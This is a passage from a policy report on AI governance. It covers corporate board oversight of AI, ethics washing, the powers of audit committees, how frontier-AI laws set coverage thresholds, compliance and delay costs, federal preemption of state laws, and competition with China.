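| AI risk is part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% | 48% |
| At least one board committee is responsible for AI | 11% | 40% |
| AI features in the description of directors' qualifications | 26% | 44% |

Boards most often assigned AI oversight to their audit committees, whose members usually know accounting and already had a full agenda. Smaller companies were further behind. ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, found that about a third of the S&P 500 disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024 and about a fifth had a director with AI expertise. A company can start disclosing oversight without doing anything new, so part of the rise in EY's figures may be due more to companies answering investors' questions than to directors doing more work.

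Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey.

The value of expertise depends on what kind it is. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (2005), by Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu, examined 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Share prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise, but investors did not react to other kinds of financial experience, such as having run a company. Investors can be wrong, and they were judging the likely effect on share value. But if they were right, a director who has used AI in a retail business may add little to a committee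 that has to decide whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted.

Directors who know a subject well are more likely to notice when an explanation makes no sense. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in complicated credit products while its board's risk committee consisted of the head of a museum, the head of an industrial company and an investor. Even experts might have missed the losses, since traders had concealed some of them and managers had played down the danger.

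### Ethics for show

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company or government sets up an ethics body to improve its image or avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), after serving on an expert group that wrote AI guidelines for the European Commission. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, the group softened the list and dropped the phrase "red lines" under pressure from members who represented industry.

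Google's council fits the charge fairly well, since Google gave it no power and abandoned it at the first sign of trouble. Axon's board fits less well, because the company could have ignored its advisers and announced face recognition in 2019, yet it kept the feature off its cameras for years. A company may remain free to disregard advice, but doing so is harder when it has promised to publish that advice.

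Even a single committee can be partly for show. Mark Beasley, Joseph Carcello, Dana Hermanson and colleagues interviewed 42 members of American audit committees for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009). Many described real efforts to question managers, and some had turned down seats on committees they thought were ceremonial. But the interviews also revealed routines that existed mainly for appearance. Someone reading only a published charter or member list could not have distinguished these routines from real oversight.

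The more effective bodies all control something that managers need or would prefer to keep to themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, made the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, gave it a budget for its own advisers, and required it to set up a channel for employees' complaints. A finance chief who dislikes the auditor's findings cannot simply dismiss the auditor, and a worried accountant can reach the directors without going through her manager.

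OpenAI's safety committee has some rights over information and resources comparable to those of an audit committee. It can also halt releases, a power audit committees don't need. Anthropic's trust controls appointments, but its public description does not mention a technical staff or a say in particular launches. The White House accord does not let the directors' committee choose the external auditor or set its fee. If managers do both, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please them.

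None of these arrangements resolves the objection that Jackson (2026) raised in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A good board makes the company more likely to decide well, but the people outside the company who would bear the harm still have no part in choosing the directors.

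## Who is covered, what the rules cost and which government decides

A law that limits developers' freedom to release models has to identify which developers it covers, ideally before their models hurt anyone. Lawmakers have mostly done this by the computing power used in training, often together with revenue. They can also consider how many people use a model or what it can do.

### Four ways to draw the line

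Computing power is a popular threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above the threshold in the American state laws.

A fixed threshold weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*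 (2026), as introduced in July, officials would have to consider such gains when they review the threshold but could only raise it, even though greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

A revenue test is easy to check and exempts small businesses, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model in California without having to publish a safety framework, because that duty starts at $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test but requires developers to meet both, so the same laboratory would also be exempt from the Act's stricter duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier safety bill, was sceptical of tests based on a developer's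 size and preferred computing power combined with other measures.

The more users a model has, the further a fault in it could spread. The EU presumes that a model has a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and wide reach is one of several grounds for classing a model as a systemic risk. But counting customers doesn't work for a model that only its developer uses.

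Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though a provider can try to rebut this. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and testers may then underestimate them.

### A small company with a borrowed model

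Suppose a company with 20 staff and $4 million in yearly revenue downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company trains it further on 200 million tokens of insurance documents and sells the result as a chatbot for people making claims. The extra training takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 1/250,000 of the original amount.

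| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | About 10<sup>23</sup> operations, under the Commission's guidelines | No |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the Commission can also designate a model | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Probably not |
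| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large" developer also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; a "very large" one has over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Probably not, but the wording is less clear |
| California's AB 2013 | None | Yes |

The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The insurance company would have to do about 83,000 times as much training to pass that threshold. Other parts of the AI Act could still apply to its chatbot.

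The American definitions are trickier. California counts both the original training and any later training when classifying a model as a frontier model, so the insurance chatbot qualifies. But a frontier developer must itself have used the required computing power, or intend to, and the small company has not. The FRONTIER Act also counts both stages of training but is less clear about whose computing power matters. A court would probably still find that the company is not a frontier developer. If it did not, the company would have to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents, but it would not face the audits required of larger developers. The June draft would have avoided the problem because, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, it required even an ordinary frontier developer to have more than $50 million in revenue.

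AB 2013 is the only American law that clearly applies, if Californians can use the chatbot. The company would have to post a summary of the data it used, which it should be able to write in a few days.

### The cost of paperwork

Most official cost estimates concern other kinds of AI rule:

- In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. It had ordinary business software in mind. A study for the Commission added €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to build a quality management system from nothing.
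- In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports on frontier models would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million. It covers reporting the results of tests, not running them.
- California's privacy agency first put the cost of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits at $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 for each of some 52,000 businesses. It later narrowed the rules and cut the estimate to $1.2 billion.

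AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) uses Californian privacy rules and the Commerce Department's plans as benchmarks, and warns that AI legislation could cost billions across the economy. Costs could reach that level if the legislation covered every business that uses automated tools. A law limited to frontier AI covers only a handful of developers, though each faces a much larger bill.

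Suppose a developer employs 50 people on testing, reporting and audits at $500,000 each a year, and spends another $25 million on outside assessors and computing time. The total is $50 million a year. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so $50 million would be less than 5% of the cost of one such run. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so $50 million would be at most about 1.5% of its AI spending. The leading developers already test their models and publish system cards, so some of the $50 million would not be an extra cost.

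These assumptions could easily be several times too high or too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that a company would spend an average of $91,000 a year assessing its financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies found they had spent an average of $4.4 million in the first year. The survey included auditors' fees, which the official estimate left out, but that explains only part of the gap. AI might reduce costs, since models can already draft much of the documentation, though a regulator would want to know who had checked it.

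### The cost of delay

Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than the compliance paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $3 billion a year to the developer's sales, and rivals will make it obsolete on a date the developer cannot change. A one-month delay would then cost the developer $250 million in sales, five times the yearly compliance bill above. The loss is smaller if rivals have to wait as well.

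Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes a developer wait for approval. A licence would, and so would a government test that must finish before release. Opponents who complain of "compliance costs" often mean this kind of delay, and their case is much stronger against an open-ended licence than against a duty to publish. A company that already spends six months testing might lose no time if officials worked alongside its staff.

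### Whether the rules favour large companies

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest. Privacy law has also put small companies at a disadvantage. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the EU's general data protection law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

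Frontier laws' exemptions for small companies cover the insurance chatbot, but they are less reassuring for a challenger that wants to build its own frontier model. France imposes extra labour rules on companies with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below that threshold, apparently because some avoid growing to stay outside the rules. A start-up could likewise stop training at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But a company that can afford such a run can probably afford to write a report on it, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers introduce the expensive duties gradually.

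Developer liability is a harder problem for small companies that rely on open-weight models. If a developer could be liable for whatever strangers do with its open weights, it might stop releasing them, and an insurance company that uses them would lose its model even if no law covered it directly. The White House (2026) wants to bar states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. This would protect open-weight releases, but it would also shield a developer that had ignored an obvious danger.

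It also matters whether rules target models or their uses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out the argument that rules on models put the burden on developers and leave users free, while rules on uses leave developers free to experiment. It adds that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and often much more so. Under such rules, a hospital, a bank and a school would each have to assess the same model, and none of them could examine how it was trained.

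### Federal or state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law on frontier models took effect three weeks later as planned.

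Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law. The proposals have differed mainly in what they would put in place of the state rules:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | No state regulation of AI development | A "minimally burdensome" standard and no new regulator |
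| House draft, June 2026 | A three-year freeze on laws specifically about developing models | Safety frameworks, incident reports and private audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States may go further | A federal minimum |

The White House would let states keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their child-protection laws, and control over zoning and their own use of AI. The June draft also left in place state laws on how people use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws do not separate development from use. If a state requires a safer chatbot for children and the company has to retrain its model to comply, a court would have to decide whether the law regulates development or use.

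According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, the June draft would displace AB 2013 and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. The draft displeased industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

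The July version narrowed the clause. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is meant to cover only the subjects the federal law takes over. AB 2013 would therefore probably survive, because it deals with training data rather than catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act outline leaves the most authority to the states, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". ARI and its fellow signatories had asked the Senate for the same approach in September, while senators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws.

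#### The case for one rule

A developer cannot sensibly train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They also think some state bills may violate the constitutional limit on burdening interstate trade. That would be hard to establish after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

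The federal government also has resources that no state has, such as classified intelligence about hostile hackers and a testing body with experience of unreleased models. It seems better to give the power to stop a launch to one accountable federal decision-maker than to fifty states, because that power is so drastic.

The complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker, at least for frontier models. CCIA, a technology trade association, listed differences between California's law and an earlier text of New York's, such as whether a catastrophe starts at 50 casualties or 100. New York then amended its law to follow California's. Deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, but a company can meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere and send the same facts to each office. The burden would grow if twenty states each required their own audit.

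#### The case for state experiment

Congress has yet to act, but federal drafters have copied rules that states already passed. The June draft took most of its frontier duties from the state laws, and Illinois enacted a yearly audit before any federal equivalent existed. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy". If Congress had imposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, federal drafters would have had much less to copy.

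State laws can produce good evidence of what works. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted these laws, and found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Frontier laws will not allow that comparison, because every state gets the same models. States can still test whether a rule is workable by tracking how many incidents companies report, what an audit costs and whether an office can read what it receives.

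That is a good reason not to freeze state law before the first audit in Illinois, but a weaker reason to keep state rules permanently once a stronger federal law exists. The preemption in the White House recommendations is the hardest to defend, because it would stop states from regulating AI development without giving the job to any new federal body. The FRONTIER Act does offer federal oversight in exchange for limiting state power, but states could no longer fill the gap if the federal agency later lost its budget or interest.

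### Competition with China

In its recommendations, the White House says state laws must not conflict with the national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", and the law scholar Kevin Frazier cited the race with China in testimony to a House committee. The worry is that a country will fall behind if it regulates AI and its rivals do not.

Companies such as DeepSeek became serious competitors while China required a security assessment before public launches. This is good evidence that testing before release need not cripple an industry. But China's assessment does not cover internal use, so an American rule that covered it could slow research in a way that China's does not.

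A rule slows a country more if it stops development than if it only delays release. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new law makes them hold each finished model for a month while work on the next continues. Their lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If the law instead stops all development for two weeks after every eight weeks of work, progress is a fifth slower for as long as the law lasts, and the lead could eventually disappear. A duty to publish a safety framework delays neither release nor development. The argument that regulation would let China catch up is therefore strong against repeated pauses in training, moderate against long waits before release and weak against disclosure.

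Some rules could protect an American lead over China. Chinese hackers who steal a developer's model weights get the result of a billion-dollar training run without paying for it, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to explain how they secure their weights. Neither can do much to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights from abroad.
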